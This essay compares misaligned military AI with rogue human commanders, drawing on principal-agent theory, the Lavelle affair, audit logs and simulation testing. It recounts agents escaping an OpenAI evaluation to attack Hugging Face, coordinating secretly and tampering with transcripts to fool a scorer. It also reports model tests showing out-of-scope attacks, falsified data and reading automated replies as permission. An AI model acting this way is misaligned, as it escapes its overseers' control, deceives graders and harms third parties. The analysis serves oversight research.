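# Ways misaligned military AI may be easier to control than rogue human commanders

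## The comparison between a rogue commander and a misaligned military AI

A rogue commander is an officer who knowingly uses military force against orders or without authority. A misaligned AI system competently pursues a goal other than the one its operators intended. Either can leave a government with military power that it pays for but does not direct, so people often compare the AI to the officer, usually as a warning. But the two also differ in ways that could make the AI easier to control, if those differences hold up in practice. An army can record what software does, test it in simulated battles, monitor it continuously and replace it with an earlier version. The software may also lack the political ambitions that have moved some generals.

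The general form of this argument comes from Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, who wrote in 2023 that AI systems will probably be much easier to control than people. His reasons were that developers choose what a model sees and how it learns, that a model has no legal rights it could use to resist, and that researchers can reset it and repeat an experiment. Pope made a similar case later that year with Nora Belrose, also an AI researcher. They wrote about AI in general, and Pope compared it with employees, schoolchildren and citizens, so applying the argument to soldiers needs separate support. Pope also worried that such controllable systems would concentrate power in whoever owned them.

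### What military AI does in late 2026

Most military AI is used to advise people. The US government's Maven Smart System, developed by Palantir, combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps for commanders and analysts. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, or roughly one every three minutes, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The figure does not show how much of the target selection the software did. But unless staff had vetted many targets beforehand or worked on them in parallel, nobody spent long on each one.

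Developers can build smaller tools quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, described technologists who prototyped dozens of apps while working beside US Transportation Command staff during the Iran war. Some of the new tools are AI agents, which plan and take actions through software or machines over many steps. According to its developers, one agent cut a cyber workflow at the Army's 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*).

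The US military is developing more independent systems. *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, summarises a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of ten projects. The military's main priority among them is automatic target recognition. Special Operations Command is developing software called CHAOS that would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together autonomously. Cyber Command is building an agent-based system for cyber operations with Johns Hopkins University. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller units, partly for urgent decisions when the link to higher command has failed. Of these systems, the Marine Corps agents come closest to the position of a commander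 in the field, although they still assist the Marines beside them.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) quotes the most common definition of an autonomous weapon, from a US Defense Department directive: a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". As officials describe it, Maven does not meet this definition, because commanders still make the decisions. But a misaligned AI adviser can still do harm by skewing a target list, because loyal officers will carry out the strikes.

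### What counts as misaligned

Many military software failures don't involve misalignment. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. The battery was performing its intended task, but badly. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, explains why a system that competently pursues an unintended goal is a different problem.

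Improving a military AI's performance usually makes it more reliable, but it can make misalignment worse. For example, a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets becomes better at finding them. Testing may also miss misalignment, because a system with the wrong goal can appear to behave correctly as long as test conditions hold. Errors from misalignment also compound. An unreliable logistics program wastes some effort, while a misaligned one keeps working towards the wrong goal and is more likely to resist correction.

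CNAS describes two experiments that show how an AI system can learn a wrong goal. In one, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. In the other, an agent learned to run through obstacle courses to a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. Neither system had any concept of deception. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing about strategy and deceit, could in principle knowingly conceal a wrong goal. CNAS considers this a real concern but acknowledges that researchers have so far seen the most severe misbehaviour in experiments, some of them contrived, and less in ordinary use.

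Misalignment differs from hacking in that it can emerge from training without an adversary's interference. A hacked system and a misaligned one may look identical from the outside, and many of the same tools help against both. A related danger is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition that someone builds into a system during development so that it will serve a person other than the lawful authority.

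Misuse of a military AI by its owner is a separate problem from misalignment. If a general orders a drone fleet to surround parliament and it obeys, the drones are aligned with him. He is a rogue commander with better equipment, and making the drones more controllable only helps him.

### How officers defy their governments

Human defiance varies in severity. An officer can bend orders by formally obeying them while working towards a different result. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* lists foot-dragging and damaging leaks to the press alongside open disobedience. Unauthorised use of force is more serious. A commander attacks, or moves troops to attack, without permission, perhaps sincerely believing that the country needs it. In a mutiny, troops collectively reject their superiors' authority, while a coup targets the government itself.

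*How to Kill a Military Career*, a political science paper, observes that apart from coups, the standard worries about armies (influence, tension, compliance, monitoring) are hard to separate. For example, Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, study Douglas MacArthur's insubordination under President Truman in the Korean War together with Colin Powell's blocking of President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, though the first dispute was over a war and the second over personnel policy.

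Bending orders has the clearest counterpart in existing AI. The robotic arm satisfied its raters without moving the object. Unlike an officer who bends orders, though, the arm did not know it was defying anyone, and many of the methods for controlling officers depend on that knowledge.

### The principal-agent account

Economists call a party that delegates a task the principal, and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent may have other aims, and usually knows things about the work that the principal does not. *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) treats the civilian government as the principal and the military as its agent, which either "works" or "shirks".

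*Agency Theory*, a paper that assesses Feaver's model for African states, points out that an army that vigorously pursues a goal its government does not share is still shirking. Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, describes shirking as accomplishing the task according to the agent's preferences instead of the principal's. Apart from the word "preferences", this is almost the definition of a misaligned AI system.

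Feaver's central claim is that obedience depends on a calculation. Call the officer's gain from getting his own way G, the chance that civilians detect it p, the chance that they then punish him q, and the cost of the punishment to him C. Put roughly, he shirks when

G > p × q × C.

Feaver added q, the probability that detected defiance is punished. Earlier principal-agent work assumed that punishment automatically follows detection, but in armed forces it often doesn't. Honour and professional ethics enter on the left-hand side because they make defiance less attractive in itself. *Principled Agents (2017)* extends the theory to include the culture of each armed service.

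Feaver built the theory for everyday disputes in democracies whose soldiers accept that civilians may punish them. He called a coup "the ultimate in shirking" but thought the theory would need modifying for coup-prone states. *Agency Theory* disagrees, arguing that what matters is whether civilians can monitor and punish the army at all, regardless of whether the army accepts their right to do so. The disagreement matters for AI because no one can count on software to accept an authority the way an officer corps does.

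Feaver lists six means of monitoring and five kinds of punishment. For a comparison with AI, these controls fit under five headings if dismissal counts as removal rather than punishment.

| Means of control | For an officer | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Screening, commissioning, promotion | Choice of developer and model, training, tests before deployment |
| Instruction | Orders, rules of engagement, limits on delegated authority | Training objectives, written specifications, operators' prompts, limits on access |
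| Monitoring | Audits, inspections, the press, rival services | Logs (stored records of inputs, outputs and actions), automated monitors |
| Punishment | Rebuke, loss of privileges, court martial | No obvious counterpart |
| Removal | Withdrawal of authority, dismissal | Withdrawal of permissions, shutdown, rollback to an earlier version |

Selecting a military AI poses the same difficulty as selecting a commander, since a candidate for command has an incentive to seem more diligent than he is, and a model can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. Feaver also finds it plausible that the temperament that wins battles makes for a difficult subordinate. CNAS describes a similar problem in AI, where armed forces need systems that are capable of secrecy, deception and force when authorised, without those habits affecting the rest of their behaviour.

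A military AI may be worse than a human commander at grasping the purpose of its instructions. Many Western armies say they follow mission command. Hepworth and colleagues describe this as a philosophy in which leaders set the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, then trust subordinates to work out the rest. It depends on a shared understanding of the purpose. A rogue commander generally understands his orders and rejects them. The coin-seeking agent's problem arose earlier, because its designers had the right purpose in mind but it learned a different one.

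The main difference is that a misaligned AI is harder to punish than a rogue commander. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that fines, prison and disgrace have no clear effect on a system that does not by default value money, freedom or reputation, though they matter a great deal to an officer with a career to lose. In Feaver's inequality, C falls to zero, which makes the whole right-hand side zero. Detection then deters nothing, however good the monitoring, and is useful only if someone acts on it. Developers could try to give the system something to lose, but Kolt warns that this may backfire, because an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

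Kolt adds that incentives often don't address the problem with AI agents, which tend to fail through lack of competence, whereas human agents tend to fail through motive. This describes unreliable systems well but not misaligned ones, which are competent by definition. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) give an account that fits misaligned systems better in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, where they argue that biased training data or badly defined objectives can make an AI system's outputs diverge from the principal's goals without any self-interest. The principal-agent framework still applies, but the government loses deterrence and has to rely on selection, instruction, monitoring and removal where it would use punishment with people.

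### Four questions inside "easier to control"

Whether AI is easier to control than an officer depends on four things that an armed force could in principle measure: how often the agent defies its principal, how soon somebody notices, whether anybody can stop it, and how much harm it does first. An agent can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an officer may plot unnoticed for a year but do no damage until the last day. A fault in a drone fleet might be noticed within seconds, but only after the drones have fired.

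Total harm is roughly the number of defiant episodes, times the harm per hour, times the hours until someone ends each episode. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system defies its operators a tenth as often as officers defy their superiors, and that its operators stop it in a tenth of the time, but that it does harm a hundred times faster. Total harm would be the same. If nobody can stop the system, an episode could last indefinitely, so a low rate of defiance is much less reassuring.

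All of these numbers are hard to get. Bessner and Lorber chose cases in which there is little doubt that insubordination occurred, which suggests that many other cases are open to argument. AI failures are easier to count in tests, but test conditions differ from those of war. An officer is a single agent, but a force that runs ten thousand copies of a model has to decide whether to count a fault they all share once or ten thousand times.

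## Records of what an AI system did

Counting how often an agent defies its principal requires a record of what the agent did. Governments learn what officers did largely from reports by the officers' own staffs and from people willing to talk. An AI system runs on a computer, so its owner can automatically store almost all of its inputs and outputs, and much of the computation in between.

### What an owner can store

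An input log contains the operator's prompt, the sensor data and any documents or messages that reached the model. If the owner also records which version of the model was running, investigators can use the log to prove what information and orders the system had. They can show that a bad strike began with a bad order, but the log won't include what a minister told the operator by phone beforehand.

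An action log records each command the system issued and each result it received. The log can prove what the system did and in what order, but it is weak evidence of why the system did it. A reconnaissance drone that leaves its route produces much the same log whether it misread the map or was pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

To learn why an AI system acted, investigators turn to its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. This reasoning is mostly in plain language, and generals have never had a comparable record of a subordinate's reasoning. But the chain of thought is still text that the model produced, and it can leave out what drove the decision.

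Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while processing an input. Together they make up the whole computation, but researchers can interpret only parts of them. They also take up too much space to save at every step, but an owner who has kept the inputs and the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) can usually run the model again and recompute them closely enough.

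Who holds these records depends on where the model runs. An armed force that runs the model on its own computers can keep all the records. If it rents access to a model on the developer's servers, it may see only its own prompts and the model's answers, and would have to ask the developer for the rest.

The owner can protect a log from tampering by storing it where the system has no permission to change it and giving a second party a copy. The owner can also add to each entry a digital fingerprint computed partly from the previous entry, so that later edits are detectable. These measures protect entries only after they reach the log, so if the system can falsify them before then, the record will be false. A drone that has lost its link also has to carry its log with it, so the enemy may destroy both.

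### General Lavelle and the sergeant

General John Lavelle took command of the US Seventh Air Force in Saigon in July 1971. The United States had largely stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968, but American escorts could still carry out what the military called protective reaction strikes, hitting air defences that fired at US aircraft or were "activated against" them. The Air Force's inspector general later found that Lavelle had ordered 28 missions, comprising 147 sorties, that broke this rule and led to false reports.

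Clodfelter (2026), in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later*, takes Lavelle's side and describes how the false reports came about. On January 23, 1972, after American fighters bombed the airfield at Dong Hoi, the crew of the unarmed reconnaissance plane they were escorting radioed that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle said that they could not report "no reaction". He explained afterwards that North Vietnam had linked its radars, so he counted any American aircraft over the North as under active threat. His director of operations passed this down as an order to report enemy fire. The report form had options for missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and MiG fighters but not for radar, and the analysts chose guns. They did the same after later missions, while separate, accurate reports went up to Lavelle.

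The false reports went onto punch cards for a computer, and the director of operations doubted that anyone above the rank of sergeant looked at them. Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist at Udorn air base in Thailand, did look at them, and he wrote to his senator that pilots were regularly claiming ground fire they had not received. The letter reached the Air Force chief of staff in early March 1972, and Lavelle lost his command within weeks. He retired two ranks lower, officially for "personal and health reasons". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the strikes came to light only because Franks wrote that letter.

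Whether Lavelle had permission took much longer to investigate, and people still disagree about it. The new evidence came from President Nixon's secret recordings of his own office. On February 3, 1972, Nixon told his ambassador to South Vietnam that General Creighton Abrams, Lavelle's superior, could hit missile sites: "Do it, but don't say it." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (2007) used these recordings to reopen the case. The magazine called the authorisation for the strikes of February and March 1972 "unequivocal".

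President Obama asked the Senate in August 2010 to restore Lavelle's rank, as *Lavelle and the Nixon Tapes* recounts, but a Senate committee refused that December. A second inquiry reported in 2015. Congress restored one of his two lost stars in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, 45 years after his death. Clodfelter wants the other restored, and complains that both inquiries missed papers that stayed classified until late 2015.

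The tapes don't clear Lavelle as completely as his defenders think. A conversation in February 1972 could not have authorised a raid in November 1971. By Clodfelter's count, about 70 percent of the disputed strikes came after Nixon's change of policy, so the case for the other 30 percent or so depends on hints from Lavelle's superiors. The defence secretary had privately told him to make maximum use of the authority he had. Lavelle also said that Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had advised him to carry out one of the November raids, but Moorer denied telling him to plan it in advance. According to WGBH's *Family fights for honor of rogue Vietnam general* (2012), Lavelle did not know about the Oval Office discussion. Whether he was a rogue commander depends on whether he knew he had permission, and the recording is poor evidence of that, though it is good evidence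 that the president wanted such strikes.

Automatic logging would have fixed part of this. If an AI system had planned the Dong Hoi raid, its logs could have recorded Lavelle's exact words and the crew's radio call, and no analyst would have had to pick the least inaccurate of four boxes on a form. However, the log's designer could also forget to include radar, as the form's author did. The conversations that mattered most to Lavelle's guilt took place among his superiors, and a log of the AI system would not have recorded any of them. The armed forces would probably also classify the log. Franks could expose the false reports because he handled them himself, and if only a few cleared engineers could open the log, fewer people would be able to do what he did.

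### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents carried out a large unauthorised attack, and the company had kept extensive records. It was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off, and had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But many of them found ways to communicate, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

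The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to an evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal server, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
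| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were responsible, although it held much of the evidence throughout. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises earlier signals that the company missed or did not act on. The attribution also depended on Hugging Face's records. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The match between the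 two companies' evidence is persuasive because they collected it separately.

The records proved very detailed once people started reading them. Wijk and colleagues used about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw chains of thought, and the contents of an improvised message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of those agents, nearly all copies of two models, joined the attack on Hugging Face.

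A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part, but it didn't report the others. In Vietnam one person in the chain objected and wrote a letter, whereas none of the 1,200 agents at OpenAI did the equivalent. The logs were therefore the only record of what had happened, and they were of no use until a person looked at them.

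### What the agents were after

Even a full record of what an AI system did can leave its motive in dispute. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported, based on Hugging Face's findings, that the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's August report similarly describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no legitimate solution to steal.

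The two accounts are more similar than they sound. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. Another AI model made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully.

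The agents' stated reason, that they were stuck on tasks they couldn't complete honestly, also fits evidence that doesn't depend on what they wrote about themselves. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The transcripts are also evidence of whether the agents knew they were overstepping. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A sentence like that in an officer's diary would be strong evidence against him at trial. The robotic arm that fooled its camera had no such thought. If the written reasoning is a fair guide, these agents were closer to Lavelle as his accusers saw him, a commander who knew the rule and broke it.

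### How much the investigators could trust

Most of the transcripts ran to many millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, which was too much for three investigators to read in six days on OpenAI's premises. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack and accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved. In one case it did not say explicitly that an agent's plainly deceptive act was deceptive. The investigators found no specific instance of it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

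Their understanding of the incident changed as OpenAI gave them more data. They started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. A later check showed that these contained only around 30 percent of the relevant agent activity, and OpenAI invited them back to study a set that covered a little over 90 percent. If they had stopped at the first set, their account would have been badly incomplete, even though the logs were real and honestly supplied.

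Agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked on ways to tamper with them, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsified results. The investigators detected only small, obvious tests of tampering, and they acknowledge that better tampering would have been harder to see. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two groups may be describing different logs, but neither report reconciles the claims. Keeping the main record out of the agents' reach seems to have helped. Agents could edit log files inside their own test environments, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a different mechanism recorded those.

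OpenAI deserves credit for allowing an outside investigation, as Wijk and colleagues say. But it also set the dates they could examine, kept the power to redact non-public information and limited them to thirty direct quotations from raw chains of thought, to protect its intellectual property. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong thought these terms were far too restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US investigators get after a plane crash. An armed force investigating its own AI would have the same conflict of interest, and could also use secrecy law to restrict access.

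### The white-box dispute

In their 2023 argument that AI can be controlled, Pope and Belrose described AI systems as "white boxes", meaning that a developer can easily inspect and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Training depends on this access because it adjusts those numbers directly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the label is misleading because most readers will think it means that people understand what is in the box. A developer can read every number in a model and still have little idea why it did something.

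Both sides are describing the same system, and for military purposes the word they choose matters less than what access to the system makes possible. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from millions of episodes in past training and evaluation runs. It found that models had earned rewards for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this kind of probing became more common during one training run that fed into the main attacking model. No board of inquiry could replay Lavelle's years as a junior officer and count how often his superiors had rewarded him for stretching an order. This advantage supports Pope and Belrose, but OpenAI's review came too late to prevent the attack and was outside the scope of the independent investigation.

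Byrnes also has a point, since OpenAI's review relied largely on reading what the models had written, much as one would review what a talkative person had said. The outside investigators could not run the main model again to test their theories because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it as part of containing the incident. That was sensible, but it removed the best source of evidence. METR has called for deeper inquiries that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that one such inquiry could take weeks or months.

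### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

If investigators mostly read chains of thought, their conclusions depend heavily on whether those are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by slipping hints into questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact figures are not very informative today.

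The kind of task seems to matter more. METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with hints that took work to use, and the models nearly always wrote that work down. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that longer chains of thought generally made a model's behaviour easier to detect. This suggests that military logs would be most informative about long, complicated schemes, which a model has to reason through step by step, and least informative about snap judgements, such as whether a vehicle is a tank or a bus.

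The Hugging Face transcripts fit this pattern. The plan ran for days, and the agents wrote about it very openly, including their attempts to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents did so little to hide their reasoning. One possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents had little reason to learn to disguise them. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat. It learned to stop mentioning the intention and often went on cheating. An armed force that bought a model trained that way couldn't easily tell that its clean-looking logs were worthless.

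## Testing an AI system in simulation before deployment

Simulation lets an armed force look for problems before it deploys an AI system, whereas logs only show what the system has already done. Testers can put a model into an invented crisis, record what it does, restore it to its starting state and run it again, as many times as their budget allows.

Pope argued that AI is easier to control than people partly because a model can be tested repeatedly without remembering earlier trials. Suppose an army stages a fake coup to find out whether a colonel would join a real one. This works only once, because the next time he will recognise the approach and know which answer his superiors want. The army also can't find out which detail swayed him, because that takes two trials that differ only in that detail. With a model, testers can change one sentence of the orders and keep the rest of the crisis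 the same.

### Screening people for nuclear duties

For the jobs with the highest stakes, armed forces screen people instead. Since the 1960s the US Defense Department has run the Personnel Reliability Program for people with access to nuclear weapons or a role in launching them. A certifying official interviews each candidate and reviews his background investigation, medical and psychological history, drug tests and competence at the job. Once the official approves someone, supervisors, colleagues and doctors are supposed to report anything that might affect his judgement, such as heavy drinking or debt, and the official can then suspend or remove him.

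In the mid-1970s the program covered well over 100,000 people and removed about 5,000 a year. From then until 1990, it removed roughly 2.5 to 5 percent each year. All of them had passed the initial screening, so either the screening missed something or they changed afterwards. But typical reasons for removal were drugs, alcohol, illness and poor work, so the figures are a poor guide to how many of these people would have misused a weapon. The program looks for signs that someone might be unreliable in a crisis, but doesn't observe them in one.

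Officers also know when someone is examining them. In 2014 the Air Force found that about 90 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, whom the program had certified as reliable, had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and kept quiet.

### How much a run of clean trials proves

A simulation can produce thousands of trials, and there is a simple way to work out what a clean record is worth. Suppose a system misbehaves with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

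(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean trials is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If the true rate were higher, a clean record this long would occur less than one time in twenty.

Whether an error rate of 0.1 percent is good enough depends on how often the system acts. Over the roughly 2,000 Maven-assisted strikes on Iran, a system that picked a wrong target once in a thousand strikes would have picked about two. To show that the error rate is below one in a million, testers would need three million error-free trials. Running that many would be expensive but conceivable in simulation, and impossible with people.

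People have a different sort of evidence in their favour. Nobody has ever used an American nuclear weapon without authority. Members of the reliability program served well over a million person-years between 1975 and 1990, so by the rule of three, the rate of unauthorised use is below about three per million person-years. Much of this is due to locks on the weapons and the requirement that two people act together, though it is hard to say how much. But unlike any simulated record, this one comes from real service with real weapons.

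The 0.1 percent figure for a model also depends on three assumptions that are easy to violate. The first is that the trials are independent. If testers run 30 scenarios a hundred times each, and the system tends to either pass or fail all hundred runs of a scenario, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the bound rises to 10 percent. The other two assumptions are that the trials resemble deployment and that the system behaves in them as it would in deployment. More trials don't help if either of these two is wrong.

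Such a bound may hold only for the prompt that was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company and others tested Astra, its most capable release as of September 2026. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing, so the rule of three puts the rate below 0.015 percent. In 10,000 runs of the same task without the explanation, it falsified data 17 times, a rate of 0.17 percent, which is about 11 times the bound.

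### From the simulator to the aircraft

The US Air Force has taken one AI system from simulated combat to real flight. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a simulated dogfighting contest in which a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The simulation gave the program an advantage by always supplying its opponent's exact position. The program also relied on a kind of head-on gun attack that the Air Force forbids in training because the aircraft might collide.

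In December 2022 DARPA and the Air Force began letting AI agents fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard who could take over. DARPA reported no major problems on the early flights but found some differences from the simulated results, as it had expected. By September 2023 the X-62A was dogfighting a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. DARPA has not said who won the dogfights, but it reported that the safety pilots did not need to take over during them.

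This is a good model of how to move from simulation to reality. Developers test the software first in simulation, where crashes do no harm, then in flight with someone aboard who can intervene, and they fix it as differences between the two appear. But it is weak evidence about misalignment, because the agents had a narrow task and little opportunity to pursue anything else. Engineers can also simulate the airflow over a wing far better than they can simulate a war.

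On June 1, 2023, the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a simulated Air Force mission, but no such simulation had taken place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described a drone that earned points for destroying air defences and therefore attacked the person who could forbid a strike. He then explained that this was a thought experiment. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that even a real simulation with this result would have been no reason to abandon such drones, because testers run simulations to find behaviour like this before anyone gets hurt. He worries that if each bad result causes an outcry, developers will learn to hide them.

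### Simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since run a simulation in which an AI system, Astra, did overstep its orders. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it difficult cybersecurity challenges in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of everything Astra did, so it could not reach a real system. AISI also switched off the filters, called classifiers, that normally block such activity.

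Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). UK AISI also said in a September 28 summary that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). The reason for the difference is unclear, so the comparison between models is probably more reliable than any one percentage.

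OpenAI reports that when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, failures fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3 percent. An armed force could use this method to test its rules of engagement on the same model that will receive them, and reword them if necessary. It could not give the same human officer two versions of an order and compare what he did over hundreds of identical battles.

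Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Lavelle's defenders similarly argue that his superiors' hints amounted to approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, according to Help Net Security.

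Other tests of Astra and Sol gave very different results, as the table shows. The figures are rates of misbehaviour, and the OpenAI and Apollo results come from the system card.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target outside the task, during very hard cyber problems | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access restriction in office tasks | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
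| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Seriously misaligned actions in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completing an attack outside the task in simulated cyber challenges | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra, the newer model, did better than Sol in every test except AISI's, where it did much worse. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI designed a test with planted targets to see whether a model stuck on a very hard problem would break into something off limits. Astra never did, though OpenAI acknowledges that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. AISI's challenges offered a similar opportunity, and Astra took it in more than a quarter of runs. An armed force that had seen only one of these two results would have thought Astra either much safer or much less safe than Sol on hard cyber tasks,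 depending on which result it saw.

Tests are useful only if somebody acts on the results. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters report relaying the Wall Street Journal. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models, but this is the Italian site's own interpretation. OpenAI later released a different version, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, about seven weeks after news of the shelving.

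A rejected AI model can be easier to replace than an unfit general. An army has usually spent decades training the general, and he may have friends who oppose his removal. OpenAI rejected a model before any customer depended on it and had another ready within two months. But testing many replacements makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the test's bound has a 5 percent chance of passing. If a developer submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The problem is worse if the developer trains each version to fix whatever the last test caught, because the model may learn to pass the test without the underlying fault being fixed. An armed force buying a model should ask how many earlier versions failed, and keep some tests that the developer has never seen.

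### Models that recognise a test

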